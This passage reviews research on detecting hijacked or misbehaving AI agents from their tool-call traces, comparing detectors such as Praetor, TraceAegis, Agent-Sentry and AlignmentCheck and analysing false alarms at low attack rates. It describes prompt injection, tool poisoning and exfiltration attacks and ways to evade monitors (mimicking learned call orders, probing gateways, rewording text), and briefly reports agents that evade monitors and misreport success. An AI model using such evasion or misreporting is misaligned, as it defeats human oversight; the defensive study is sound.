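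*Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) showed that an adversary who could briefly send Anagram inputs of their choice could recover its secret pattern, and that evasion was then easier than with no randomisation. The paper also proposed a simple countermeasure, but a defender who relies on a secret still has to consider how much an attacker can learn from the detector's responses.

### From traces to graphs of events

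More recent detectors connect events across a whole machine instead of following one program's trace. They build a provenance graph of processes, files and network connections, with links recording which process read, wrote or contacted what. A program that makes ordinary-looking calls may still stand out because of what it is connected to. *Sometimes You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) showed on public data sets that attackers could consistently evade these detectors too, without changing the underlying attack.

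*MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector to cope with altered graphs. During training, the system makes changed copies of each graph, excluding changes that could not happen on a real machine, such as a direct link between a file and a network connection. It learns to represent the copies much like the original, so that a few extra links should no longer make a harmful process look benign. It then groups the representations of normal behaviour into clusters and flags anything too far from the nearest cluster.

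Sang and colleagues tested MirGuard against five kinds of manipulation, some of which also tampered with the training data. The area under the curve fell by less than 10 per cent. The detector's average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, was over 96 per cent. They based the manipulations on earlier evasion studies, so they did not test an adversary who had studied MirGuard and adapted to it. The results also depend on complete and accurate logs, because MirGuard assumes that an attacker cannot tamper with the operating system or the software that records events.

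Each kind of information that defenders added, from system-call arguments to event graphs, left attackers less room for mimicry, but none of these studies showed that mimicry had become impossible. Gao and colleagues came closest when they searched for a mimicry attack and found none, but their search covered only one attack on one server, and they gave no measured false-positive rate.

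## How can a detector learn an AI agent's normal order of tool calls?

Forrest's method worked because a Unix program makes its system calls from fixed places in its code. In an AI agent, a language model chooses each tool call as it goes, and it may choose a different sequence the next time it does the same task. So agents may not be regular enough for a detector to learn a baseline.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built automata from twelve public collections of agent traces, including coding, web browsing and customer service. They sorted the steps in each collection into 6 to 42 kinds of activity, then built an automaton with one state for each kind and one for the start. An arrow runs from one state to another if the second activity directly followed the first in the training traces, though the team dropped most arrows seen only once.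 The automata could follow new traces from the same collection almost to the end. On the collections where the team tried shuffling the steps, the automata rejected at least 99.9 per cent of the shuffled traces. Knowing an agent's last activity reduced uncertainty about its next one, measured as entropy, by 51 to 68 per cent.

The order of tool calls also seems to depend more on the tools and tasks than on the model. On a customer-service benchmark, a single automaton built from the traces of four language models fitted all four perfectly. A defender might therefore be able to keep the same baseline when the model changes. But an outsider running a similar agent might also be able to predict much of that baseline, as Wagner and Soto assumed for copies of the same Unix program.

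Cho and colleagues wanted to predict which tasks an agent would fail, not to catch attackers. An automaton that tracks only the last activity is about as permissive as stide with a window of two. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) adapts Forrest's idea into a stricter system called Praetor, which tracks more of the call order, also checks arguments, and blocks a suspicious call before it runs.

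### From benign traces to blocked calls

Dang's main example is a customer-service agent with 15 tools. In a typical session, it might read a support ticket, write a summary and send an e-mail. Praetor learns the agent's baseline as follows:

1. Collect traces of the agent doing ordinary work, and verify that they are benign. Dang used 500, of which 400 were for training and 100 for testing.
2. Turn each call into a state, made up of the tool's name and the names of the three tools called before it. Sending an e-mail after reading a ticket and writing a summary is then a different state from sending an e-mail at the start of a session.
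3. Record every transition from one state to the next, along with the arguments of the call that made it.
4. Discard states with fewer than three recorded transitions out of them, and repeat until no such states remain. (A session's last call has no transition out of it, so the rule has to treat endings separately.)
5. For each remaining transition, work out limits on the arguments.

Suppose the agent always writes a summary between reading a ticket and sending an e-mail. The baseline then has no transition from reading to sending, so Praetor blocks an e-mail that the agent tries to send right after reading a ticket, even if the e-mail is harmless.

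A transition joins two overlapping states of four tool names each, so it covers five consecutive calls. Praetor therefore accepts the same orders as stide would with a window of five, except that it discards rare sequences and marks the start of a session differently. With 15 tools, there could be up to 15⁴ = 50,625 states, but the customer-service baseline has only 450, with 620 transitions. On average, the agent may call 1.8 of its 15 tools next. If an agent often repeats a web search, its baseline includes a loop for that search, so the detector accepts ordinary retries.

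The limits in step 5 depend on the kind of argument. For an argument that takes one of a few fixed values, Praetor accepts only values from the training traces. For a numeric argument, it accepts the range seen in training plus some slack at each end. If refunds ran from 10 to 80 dollars and the slack were 10 per cent, it would accept refunds from 9 to 88 dollars.

Free text is harder to limit, because an agent rarely writes the same summary twice. Praetor uses a small language model to turn each text into a vector, a list of 384 numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It averages the training vectors *e*₁, *e*₂, … to find a centre *c*, and sets a radius

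*r* = max *D*(*eⱼ*, *c*) + ε

where *D* is the cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and ε is the slack, 0.05 in Dang's tests. If the most unusual training text lies at a distance of 0.20 from the centre, Praetor accepts any text within 0.25. A single odd text in training therefore loosens the limit for every later one. For arguments that an operator has marked as sensitive, such as file paths, Praetor skips this method and accepts only exact matches.

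While the agent runs, a gateway between it and its tools tracks the current state. If the baseline contains the transition and the arguments are within the limits, the gateway passes the call on and moves to the next state. Otherwise, it blocks the call, records it and returns an error. The state doesn't change, so the agent can try something else. The check takes about 2.2 milliseconds per call, most of it for turning text into vectors.

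Praetor blocks a call after a single mismatch, whereas stide and pH tolerated occasional ones. A false alarm can therefore make a benign task fail, so Dang counted failed tasks as well as blocked calls. In 100 benign test traces, Praetor wrongly blocked 12 calls, but only two tasks failed as a result.

### Results against standard attacks

Dang tested five families of attack. In direct and indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in the user's request or in text that a tool returns. In tool poisoning and memory manipulation, the attacker tampers with the agent's tools or its stored memories. In the fifth family, multi-step exfiltration, the attacker uses a series of calls to steal data. Dang made 1,000 attempts per family on each agent.

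The main comparison was with Aegis, a scanner designed to check calls before they run (Yuan, Su and Zhao, *AEGIS*, 2026). Aegis extracts all the text from a call's arguments, searches it for 22 patterns associated with known attacks, and applies the operator's policies. It can allow a call, block it or hold it for a person to review.

Across three agents with structured workflows, 79.0 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence, 12.8 per cent with Aegis and 2.2 per cent with Praetor. Using both reduced this to 0.8 per cent. A filter that looks for planted instructions in the agent's input, before it makes any calls, let 32.9 per cent through.

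About two thirds of the gap between Aegis and Praetor comes from multi-step exfiltration, which succeeded in 35 per cent of attempts against Aegis and none of the 3,000 against Praetor. One would expect a record of the order of calls to help here, because each call may look harmless by itself. However, the comparison involves more than order versus single calls. Dang writes that the tested version of Aegis also kept a seven-day statistical baseline of how often events occurred, whereas Yuan and colleagues list behavioural profiling as future work.

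In its designers' tests, Aegis had blocked all 48 attacks, with six false alarms in 500 benign calls. Its weaker result in Dang's tests suggests that a defence may score better on attacks its designers chose. Praetor's results need the same caution until somebody else tests it.

The results were worse for two agents with open-ended tasks:

| Agent | All attacks that succeeded | Exfiltration attempts that succeeded | Blocked exfiltration attempts that ended in an unknown tool |
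|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 1.5% | 0% | 42% |
| Operating-system automation | 3.2% | 0% | 15% |
| Database administration | 1.9% | 0% | 28% |
| Travel planning | 8.6% | 4.5% | 12% |
| Research | 12.6% | 6.8% | 8% |

The last column shows the share of blocked exfiltration attempts that a list of allowed tools alone would have stopped. For the customer-service agent, that was 42 per cent. The other 58 per cent used an allowed tool at an unusual point in the session, so only a record of the order of calls could have caught them. Detection depended more on that record for agents with more varied tools.

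Travel planning and research vary more between sessions, so the baseline has to accept more orders of tool calls, including more that suit an attacker. The research agent's baseline had 1,120 states, compared with 450 for customer service. Attacks on the research agent succeeded 12.6 per cent of the time, about the same as Aegis's average on the structured workflows. Dang concludes that Praetor suits agents with narrow, repetitive jobs and can't replace a scanner elsewhere.

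### How many earlier calls should the detector remember?

Dang varied the number of earlier tool names in each state from one to five. Each of the 200 attacks in one set, called "context-sequential", begins with benign steps and ends with a harmful call.

| Earlier names in each state | Standard attacks that succeeded | Context-sequential attacks that succeeded | Benign tasks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
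| 1 | 15% | 100% | not given |
| 2 | 8.5% | 45% | not given |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2.1% | not given | 3.2% |
| 5 | 2.0% | not given | 7.1% |

The context-sequential column resembles Tan and Maxion's result for stide, whose blind spot also disappeared once the window was long enough. But the fall from 100 per cent to zero is weaker evidence for Praetor than it appears. Dang built these attacks to expose scanners that judge each call separately, and describes them as a diagnostic, not an evaluation of Praetor. At the standard width of three, Praetor blocks all of them by design, because the baseline contains no transition to the harmful call. The figures also seem inconsistent. Without any firewall, 94 per cent of context-sequential attacks succeeded, and adding Praetor is unlikely to have raised that to 100. The higher figure may count all attacks that got past the gateway, including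 those that then failed.

Beyond a width of three, Praetor gains almost no protection against standard attacks, but more benign tasks fail. Each additional name splits the training data among more states, so benign states fall below the minimum of three recorded transitions. The Unix researchers had the same problem with long windows. The failure rates are rough, since two failures in 100 traces are consistent with a true rate from 0.2 to 7.0 per cent. Dang must have measured the rates of 3.2 and 7.1 per cent differently, because single runs of 100 traces can't produce them.

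Training on 5,000 benign traces instead of 500 reduced the share of benign tasks that failed to 0.2 per cent, while attack success stayed low at 2.6 per cent. Dang recommends a baseline of about 5,000 traces before an operator lets Praetor block anything.

Even a large baseline goes out of date when the agent changes. Dang simulated this by replacing a fifth of the agent's tools, after which 24 per cent of benign tasks failed. People then reviewed and approved 350 new sequences, and an update brought the failure rate down to 3.8 per cent. Dang estimates that the review would take 8.75 hours, or a minute and a half per sequence. A reviewer who approves a harmful sequence adds it to the baseline.

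### The tests closest to mimicry

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors, and only Dang's tested adaptive attackers. Those tests all concern outsiders who try to steer an agent past Praetor.

In one test, Dang made 1,000 traces for the customer-service agent by joining harmful endings to benign beginnings. Only 14 of them fitted the learned order. When Dang ran those 14 with the actual agent, none of the attacks succeeded, because the argument limits blocked the attacker's e-mail addresses and database queries.

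Fourteen trials are too few to show that the limits are reliable, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate of such traces runs from zero to 23.2 per cent. The 14 matches also show only how often an attack fits the learned order by chance, whereas a mimicry attacker would aim for a fit. In terms of the 2002 overlap test, the order alone allowed some harmful traces, and the outcome depended on the arguments.

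In another test, an imagined attacker had seen part of the benign training data. The attacks never succeeded when the attacker had seen 10 per cent of the traces. They succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time when the attacker had seen half, and 0.8 per cent of the time when the attacker had seen 90 per cent. The standard attacks, which used no knowledge of the baseline, succeeded more often against the same agent, at 1.5 per cent. Extra knowledge shouldn't make an attacker less successful, so the two tests probably set different goals or counted attempts differently. The 0.8 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to the most that a well-informed attacker could achieve.

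Dang's explanation for the low rate is also doubtful. According to the paper, the unseen tenth of the traces shifted the centre of the text limits by an average of 0.12. For 85 per cent of text arguments, this was more than the radius, so the attacker would aim at the wrong place. But the shift can't exceed the radius if the limits work as the paper defines them. Every training text lies within the radius, and an average of some of those texts can't be farther from the centre than the farthest text. The attacker's estimate of the centre is such an average, so it would always fall inside the limit.

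A simpler explanation is that arguments the detector will accept are easy to find but seldom useful to an attacker. Any value that passed during training will pass again at the same point in the workflow, and an attacker who has seen the traces knows many such values. But the attacker needs a value that also does harm, and how hard that is to find depends on the tool. It is much harder with a customer-service agent that writes to only one internal address than with an agent that e-mails new people every day.

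Dang also tested an attacker who could make 100 trial calls and see whether the gateway allowed or blocked each one. This attacker discovered 88 per cent of the permitted next steps, including steps that led to every sensitive tool the agent had. But only 1.2 per cent of the 1,000 attacks succeeded, because the text limits blocked about 98 per cent of the harmful arguments the attacker tried.

In these tests, most of the protection came from the argument limits. Checking the order stops most of the standard attacks, because those attackers don't know the order or don't try to follow it. An attacker who has learned the order still has to get harmful arguments past the limits. When Dang switched off the text limits, the success rate for tool poisoning rose from 3.0 to 18.5 per cent.

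Rewording can get harmful text past the limits. Dang replaced words with synonyms in 500 harmful text values, and 18 per cent of the reworded values passed. Using a larger model to turn the text into vectors reduced this only to 16.5 per cent. This is consistent with the high block rate in the previous test, because the attacker there was trying to pass off text whose meaning was far from anything in the baseline, whereas the reworded values kept a meaning that was already close to it.

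The detector has to tolerate some variation in wording, because people and language models don't phrase things the same way every time. When Dang reworded up to half of the benign test traces, no more than 4.2 per cent of tasks failed. This tolerance also lets through some harmful rewordings, because the limit is based on how closely a text resembles earlier ones, not on whether it is safe.

Exact matching on a complete list of sensitive arguments cut the share of reworded values that passed to 0.4 per cent. But somebody has to draw up that list by hand and keep it current, and the rate stays at 18 per cent for arguments that the list leaves out. Exact matching works well for a folder that the agent always uses, but badly for the name of a new customer, which the training traces can't contain.

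### Where the traces and the attacks came from

Praetor's benign traces and its attacks come from different benchmarks. The benign traces come from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use examples introduced in *ToolLLM* (2023) and built entirely with ChatGPT, with little human supervision, so they don't record a customer-service agent at work in a company. Real customers may be less predictable, which would cause more false alarms or require a looser baseline.

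Dang names *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to test how easily attackers can mislead agents, as the source of the attacks. But Dang must have changed it considerably. Of the five agents in Dang's tests, only the research agent matches one of ASB's ten scenarios. ASB has 20 ordinary tools for ten agents, fewer than Dang's research agent has alone. Its designers kept the calls simple by giving the tools no arguments, so Praetor's argument limits would have had nothing to check in the original benchmark. ASB also has no separate family for multi-step exfiltration, which accounts for most of Praetor's advantage over Aegis.

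The mixture of sources matters because a detector can tell two collections apart for reasons unrelated to harm. ASB's attacks, for example, get the agent to use special attack tools that ordinary work never involves. Dang's count of unknown tools partly addresses this, but covers only exfiltration. Phrasing and argument formats could also differ between the benchmarks, and the text limits might pick up those differences. A fairer test would use benign and harmful traces from the same agent doing the same job. Even the original ASB may be too easy, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that simple defences could reach near-perfect scores on several agent-security benchmarks, including ASB, and proposed a revised version.

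Dang, the paper's only author, designed the system, adapted the attacks and ran the comparisons. At least one detail needs clearing up before others can interpret the results. Dang gives a database-reading tool as an example of a tool missing from the customer-service agent's baseline, but elsewhere counts three learned paths that end in that tool. Dang has promised to release the code, traces and attacks when a journal accepts the paper, which would let others check the work.

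Praetor also depends on a clean baseline, as stide did. Dang advises operators to record it in a closed test environment with artificial requests. That keeps attackers out, but the artificial requests may not cover everything real users ask for, and Praetor will block whatever they miss.

Dang considers harm done entirely through permitted calls the most serious threat. Praetor learns the order of calls but not their timing, and it accepts any number of repetitions of a learned loop. An agent could therefore read far more tickets than usual without leaving its baseline. Dang suggests limiting how often an agent may repeat a loop and adding a detector for unusual volumes of activity. The tests all assume that an outsider has hijacked the agent, so they don't cover a misaligned agent that chooses its own calls.

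## Which other patterns in agent behaviour are scored, and how reliable are the scores?

Praetor checks the order of an agent's tool calls but not how often the agent repeats them. Other detectors score how often an agent takes each kind of action, how closely a whole run resembles earlier ones, or where the values in a call came from. Many of them produce a number instead of a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm.

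### How often an agent takes each action

A simple measure of frequency is action entropy, which Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, proposes computing from an agent's trace. If *p* is the share of the trace that one kind of action takes up, then

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over all the kinds of action in the trace. An agent that uses four actions equally often scores 2 bits. If one action makes up 70 per cent of the trace and three others 10 per cent each, the score drops to about 1.36 bits. An agent that only ever repeats one action scores zero.

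Entropy does not depend on the order of actions. The traces A A B B and A B A B are both half A and half B, so both score 1 bit. Nor does it depend on which action has which share of the calls. An agent that makes 70 per cent of its calls to read files and 10 per cent to delete them would get the same score if those two percentages were swapped.

Arigbabu also applies the formula to whole runs, treating each distinct sequence of steps as one outcome. This "trajectory entropy" depends on order and is zero when an agent takes the same path every time. But calculating it requires many runs, so it describes an agent's behaviour across runs and can't identify a single suspicious one.

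In Arigbabu's tests, action entropy varied with the agent's design. Across 72 synthetic runs, an agent that answered directly scored 1.00 bit, and one that planned before acting scored 2.80. Arigbabu then built an agent that writes study plans in two software frameworks, and both versions scored 2.322 bits. The recording format had reduced every run to the same five steps, and any log of five equally common steps scores log₂ 5 ≈ 2.322, whatever the steps did.

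Arigbabu calls these signals "descriptive rather than normative" and suggests treating a sudden change as a reason to look at the trace. Neither test included an attack, so the results don't show whether entropy can reveal one.

The score also depends on how much detail the log records. In SyFI TraceLab's public collection of coding-agent traces, a few tools account for most calls, and command execution is the most used. The 423,280 command calls analysed ran 1,235 different programs, and about half of the calls ran more than one program. If the log records only that the agent ran a command, listing a folder and deleting it look the same.

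### Learning whole sequences

Advani (2026) built *Trajectory Guard*, a detector that uses a recurrent autoencoder to learn what normal runs look like. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a running summary. An autoencoder compresses its input and is trained to reconstruct it from the compressed version. Trajectory Guard turns each step of a run into a vector, compresses the whole run into 128 numbers, and reconstructs the steps from those numbers. Advani trained it on 5,752 good runs and no bad ones, so it should reconstruct familiar sequences well and unfamiliar ones badly.

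A sequence can make sense by itself but be wrong for the task. Trajectory Guard therefore also turns the task description into 128 numbers and learns to place them close to those of the matching run. Training minimises

*L* = *L*(match) + 0.5 × *L*(rebuild)

where *L*(match) is small when each task lies closer to its own run than to other runs, and *L*(rebuild) is the error in recovering the steps. On Advani's validation data, matching alone gave an F1 score of 0.82 and rebuilding alone 0.75. Together they gave 0.92.

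For the main test, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three out-of-place steps into good runs. In one example, an agent looks up new music releases and a rock chart, and the altered run closes the music app between the two lookups. Trajectory Guard scored 0.88 on runs written as plain-language commands and 0.94 on structured tool calls. These scores measure how well the detector notices steps that don't belong, which a mimicry attacker would try to avoid.

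Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections of failed runs. It caught 86 per cent of 3,802 anomalous runs from a security benchmark and 92 per cent of 184 failures in multi-agent systems. Neither collection contained normal runs, so these tests couldn't measure false alarms. The detector does worse on long runs, with an F1 score of 0.96 for runs of two to five steps and 0.87 for runs of eleven or more. Advani attributes this to the fixed size of the summary, which holds less of a long sequence and makes even valid runs hard to rebuild. The method's advantage is its speed of 32 milliseconds per run, compared with at least 557 for the language models that Advani used as judges. The best of those judges scored slightly higher, at 0.95 against 0.92.

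*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) instead breaks runs into smaller pieces. One of the paper's agents helps a clinic direct patients to departments. It always looks up the symptoms first and then analyses the description. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it may then consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. TraceAegis infers from past runs that the departments are interchangeable, and splits the run into two units, one ending in each department. Both orders produce the same units, so neither causes a false alarm. The drawback is that TraceAegis also accepts the order of a run that combines departments never seen together, much as stide accepts A B E.

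TraceAegis then uses a language model to summarise when each unit is appropriate. For example, one rule might be that patients with knee or arm pain are referred to orthopaedics. A new run passes only if all its units are familiar and the rules hold. By design, new benign traces can add relations between tools to the baseline but never remove any, so the accepted order can only become looser.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on one that submits purchase requests. They recorded 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs for each. The best F1 scores were 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.936 for the purchasing agent. With the weakest of five language models, the scores were 0.814 and 0.739.

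Half of the abnormal runs are relevant to mimicry because they followed an order the detector had already seen but did the wrong thing, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist. With its best model on the clinic agent, TraceAegis caught 148 of these 150 runs. Only the rules about symptoms and departments could have exposed them, since the order was familiar. Liu and colleagues made these runs by slightly changing ordinary tasks or tool responses, and did not design them to satisfy the rules as well.

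TraceAegis was also tested at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. The agent works through five stages in a fixed order. The team planted 140 anomalies in its path, for instance by making it write its report before running the test the report should describe. TraceAegis found 132 of them, or 94.3 per cent. This detection rate doesn't account for false alarms. Every planted anomaly departed from the usual path, so the exercise didn't test an attacker who stays on it.

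### Where the values in a call came from

An agent may use the same tool to send e-mail to the same address in a legitimate run and in an attack. In an example from *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026), one user asks an agent to write to a colleague. Another user asks only for the deletion of a calendar entry, but planted text tells the agent to write to that same colleague. The address came from the user in the first run, but from text that an outsider could have written in the second.

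Agent-Sentry therefore records the source of every argument, and learns from earlier runs which combinations of sources and calls are normal. It checks calls that have outside effects, such as payments and messages, in up to three stages:

1. A classifier looks at 17 features of the call, including the tools used before it and the share of arguments that came from untrusted text. It estimates the probability that the call is malicious. Below 0.33 it allows the call, and from 0.66 upward it blocks it.
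2. For calls in between, Agent-Sentry checks sensitive values such as account numbers against a list from earlier benign runs, and checks whether each value's source is trustworthy.
3. If that doesn't settle the matter, a language model compares the call with the user's request.

The classifier trains on labelled attacks as well as benign runs, so Agent-Sentry is not purely an anomaly detector. On a benchmark its designers built, it blocked 96.8 per cent of attacks and allowed 96.4 per cent of benign runs, averaged over seven agents. Only 3.1 per cent of decisions reached the language model.

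The same system did much worse on the original tasks from the two public benchmarks that its designers had extended. It still blocked 90.9 per cent of attacks, but allowed only 64.4 per cent of benign runs. Replacing the classifier with hand-defined checks raised the share of benign runs allowed to 79.1 per cent. Sequeira and colleagues explain that the original tasks tend to leave the details to a file, as in "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill". The account number in a legitimate payment then comes from untrusted text, which was a sign of an attack in their benchmark. The original tasks also use tools in orders that the training runs didn't contain. This test had only 126 benign runs, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but a change in how users phrase their requests was evidently enough to cause many false alarms.

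Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that a mimicry attack could still succeed if it matched both the usual structure and the user's apparent intent. They also note that Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's own language model to report where each value came from. The system reduces this dependence by checking some of the reports against the text the agent has read, but a misaligned agent would still supply part of the evidence used to judge it.

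### Detectors that companies offer

In a talk at its June 2026 conference, Datadog, which sells monitoring software, presented 656 runs of agents based on Anthropic's Claude models. A detector used what Datadog calls the shape of the tool calls, meaning their number, order and variety. Every run it flagged on well-defined tasks was a case of misbehaviour (100 per cent precision), but the method failed on vague tasks. This matches Dang's finding that Praetor works better on customer service than on research.

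About 30 per cent of the misaligned runs looked completely normal until the agents' outputs were compared. The detector could miss these runs and still have a precision of 100 per cent, because precision measures only how many of the flagged runs were misaligned. Datadog used adversarial prompts to provoke misbehaviour, but it describes no attempt to make the 30 per cent look normal. If that is right, much misbehaviour looks normal even when nobody is trying to imitate the baseline. But this is a vendor's account of its own experiment, and it would need a full write-up before anyone could rely on the figures.

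Google's commercial service also starts with statistics. Fast statistical and machine-learning detectors first pick out unusual sessions, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*. A slower reasoning stage then assesses whether those sessions are threats, and a further stage can examine individual tool calls. The service works from logs, so it neither delays the agent nor stops actions before they happen. Customers have to request access. The overview lists the threats covered but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Google also keeps the old division between anomaly and misuse detection. A separate detector looks for known malicious activity, such as connections to known bad internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

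Google's design saves money by running the expensive analysis on only a fraction of sessions. As a result, a session with normal statistics may never reach the stage that examines its purpose.

### How many alerts are right when attacks are rare?

Most of the results so far come from test sets in which attacks are common. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations in 2026. In the test sets that mixed benign samples with attacks or other anomalies, the attacks and anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. In practice, successful attacks are probably a small minority of an agent's sessions.

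This matters because precision depends on how common attacks are. Let π be the share of sessions that are attacked, *t* the share of attacks that the detector catches, and *f* its false-positive rate. Then

precision = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are attacked and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are benign but flagged by mistake. When π is small, there are so many benign sessions that most alerts can be false even if *f* is modest.

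Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect on *AgentDrift*, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent traces. One of their detectors combined counts of each tool with ten other features, such as the length of the trace and the number of immediate repeats. Its AUROC, the same area under the curve that Tang and colleagues used for their hardware detector, was 0.879. This means that a randomly chosen attack would score higher than a randomly chosen benign trace almost 88 per cent of the time.

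The team set the threshold to flag 80 per cent of attacks in the training data. On new traces, this threshold caught 77.1 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 19.2 per cent of attack-free traces. At an attack rate of 2 per cent, this gives a precision of 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

If 20 of 1,000 sessions were attacked, a detector with those rates would catch about 15 of the attacks and also flag about 188 of the 980 honest sessions. An analyst would have to look through some 203 alerts to find the 15. If only one session in 1,000 were attacked, precision would fall to 0.004, or about 250 false alerts per true one. In 2000, Axelsson described the same problem for ordinary intrusion detection.

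AUROC doesn't show this, because it compares one attack with one benign trace, regardless of how many there are of each. It also doesn't show how much the detector's performance depends on the choice of benign traces. The detector flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary benign traces but 38.7 per cent of "hard negatives", which are benign traces that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2 per cent attack rate, precision was 0.117 if all the benign traces were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives.

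A neural network that used the order of the tools did better, with an AUROC of 0.936, so the order contained useful information that counts alone did not. At 2 per cent, the network's precision was 0.238, or about three false alerts per true one, but it detected only 68.2 per cent of attacks.

The table uses the same formula to estimate roughly what the other detectors' results would mean at a 2 per cent attack rate, assuming their detection and false-positive rates stayed the same. The false-positive rates for Trajectory Guard and TraceAegis are calculated from the published precision and detection figures and the mix of traces in each test.

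| Detector and test | Anomalies or attacks caught | Benign runs flagged | Precision at 2% | False alerts per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard, plain-language commands | 86% | about 9% | 0.16 | 5.4 |
| Trajectory Guard, structured tool calls | 93% | about 4% | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| TraceAegis, clinic agent, best model | 96% | about 3% | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| Agent-Sentry, its designers' benchmark | 96.8% | 3.6% | 0.35 | 1.8 |
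| Agent-Sentry, original public tasks | 90.9% | 35.6% | 0.05 | 19 |

So detectors with F1 scores above 0.9 would still raise more false alerts than true ones. A security team may accept two false alerts for each real attack, but probably not nineteen.

The 2 per cent here is an assumption, because the real rate of attacks on agents is uncertain. *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* covers a related problem, agents that misbehave without an outsider's help, for example by claiming approval that a reviewing agent never gave. It examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of evading monitors and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2 per cent of sessions. Successful hijackings could be much rarer, or more common for an agent that attackers have singled out.

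### New tools and a second benchmark

The rates in the table are for an agent that keeps doing the kind of work the detector was trained on. Abbasi and colleagues tested what happens when the work changes, first by hiding the names of some tools the detectors had learned. With all the names hidden, the AUROC of the network that reads the order of tools fell from 0.936 to 0.674. A simpler detector that used only the ten other features stayed at 0.830, because it had never used the names. The simpler detector began to outperform the network when about half the tool calls involved an unfamiliar tool.

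False alarms rose even faster, from 4.5 per cent of harmless traces when the network knew all the tools to 73.7 per cent when it knew none. This was partly because the network had a placeholder for unknown tools that never appeared in the training traces, so it had not learned how to handle it. When the team randomly replaced a fifth of the tools with the placeholder during training, the false-alarm rate stayed between 5 and 7 per cent however many tool names they hid. The AUROC still fell, but only to 0.794.

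That remedy needs few resources, but it doesn't solve the problem of setting a threshold for a new kind of work. The team also tried a detector that represents each step by its text, so it can use the information in tool names it hasn't seen before. When they left a field such as medicine or coding out of its training, it still ranked the traces in that field well, but its threshold no longer fitted. In some fields the false-positive rate rose from 0.1 per cent to as much as 10.6 per cent, and in banking and e-mail the detector caught far fewer attacks than before.

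The detectors did even worse when they were trained on one benchmark and tested on another. The team trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded runs from *AgentDojo*, another benchmark of hijacked agents. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. When the team trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo itself, using different user tasks for training and testing, the AUROCs ranged from 0.741 to 0.996. So the AgentDojo runs contain signs of an attack, but what the detectors learned from AgentDrift didn't help to find them. The benchmarks differ in several ways, including their tools and how their attacks work, so we can't tell from this test which difference caused the low scores.

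Part of the explanation is that the detectors learned how each benchmark had been made. A word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift. One of its strongest clues was the token "2026", which, by an accident of how the traces were generated, appeared in 74 per cent of benign training traces but fewer than 5 per cent of attacked ones. On AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in nearly every successful attack and in no benign run. When the classifier was trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo, it scored 0.520.

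One detector, AlignmentCheck, which Meta released, was trained on neither benchmark but still reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's tool calls with their arguments, and has it judge whether the latest call pursues a goal that the user didn't set. The model doesn't see what the tools returned, so it never reads the attacker's planted text. The word-based classifier also read content and failed, so reading content isn't enough by itself. Unlike that classifier, AlignmentCheck compares each action with the user's request, a comparison that makes sense for any set of tools. However, Meta had evaluated the monitor's instructions on AgentDojo, so the score may be a little too high.

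Even this monitor would raise mostly false alerts if attacks were rare. With an open model from Meta's Llama family, it flagged 90.0 per cent of hijacked and 17.3 per cent of benign AgentDojo runs, which gives a precision of 0.096 at a 2 per cent attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision rose to 0.320 on AgentDojo but was only 0.054 on AgentDrift. AI companies also use monitors that read content, and the precision of those monitors likewise depends on how common attacks are.

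### Why false alarms leave more room for mimicry

If a security team wants at least half of its alerts to be real at a 2 per cent attack rate, the false-positive rate can't exceed *t*/49 by the formula. For a detector that catches 80 per cent of attacks, the limit is 1.6 per cent, compared with the 19.2 per cent that Abbasi and colleagues measured for the detector based on tool counts. If the team can't improve the detector, it has to raise the threshold so that fewer honest sessions cross it.

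A higher threshold also helps an imitator. In Wagner and Soto's overlap test, it adds traces to *A*, the set that the detector accepts, and removes none, so the overlap with the harmful traces in *M* can grow but not shrink. An attacker then only has to get as close to normal behaviour as the oddest honest sessions that the security team has decided to tolerate.

How much detection the team gives up depends on how far the scores of honest and harmful behaviour overlap. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in agents, reports an extreme case. Its monitor scores individual tool calls with a small classifier, and the highest-scoring benign call, at 0.9975, scored above every malicious one. Any threshold high enough to let that call through would also have let through every attack.

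Abbasi and colleagues saw a less extreme version when they moved the network that reads tool order to an unfamiliar field. With its old threshold, it often raised far too many alerts. They used 200 unlabelled traces from the new field to reset the threshold so that the network would flag about as many sessions as before. At a 2 per cent attack rate, it then caught only 12 to 27 per cent of attacks, even though none of the attackers had tried to look normal.

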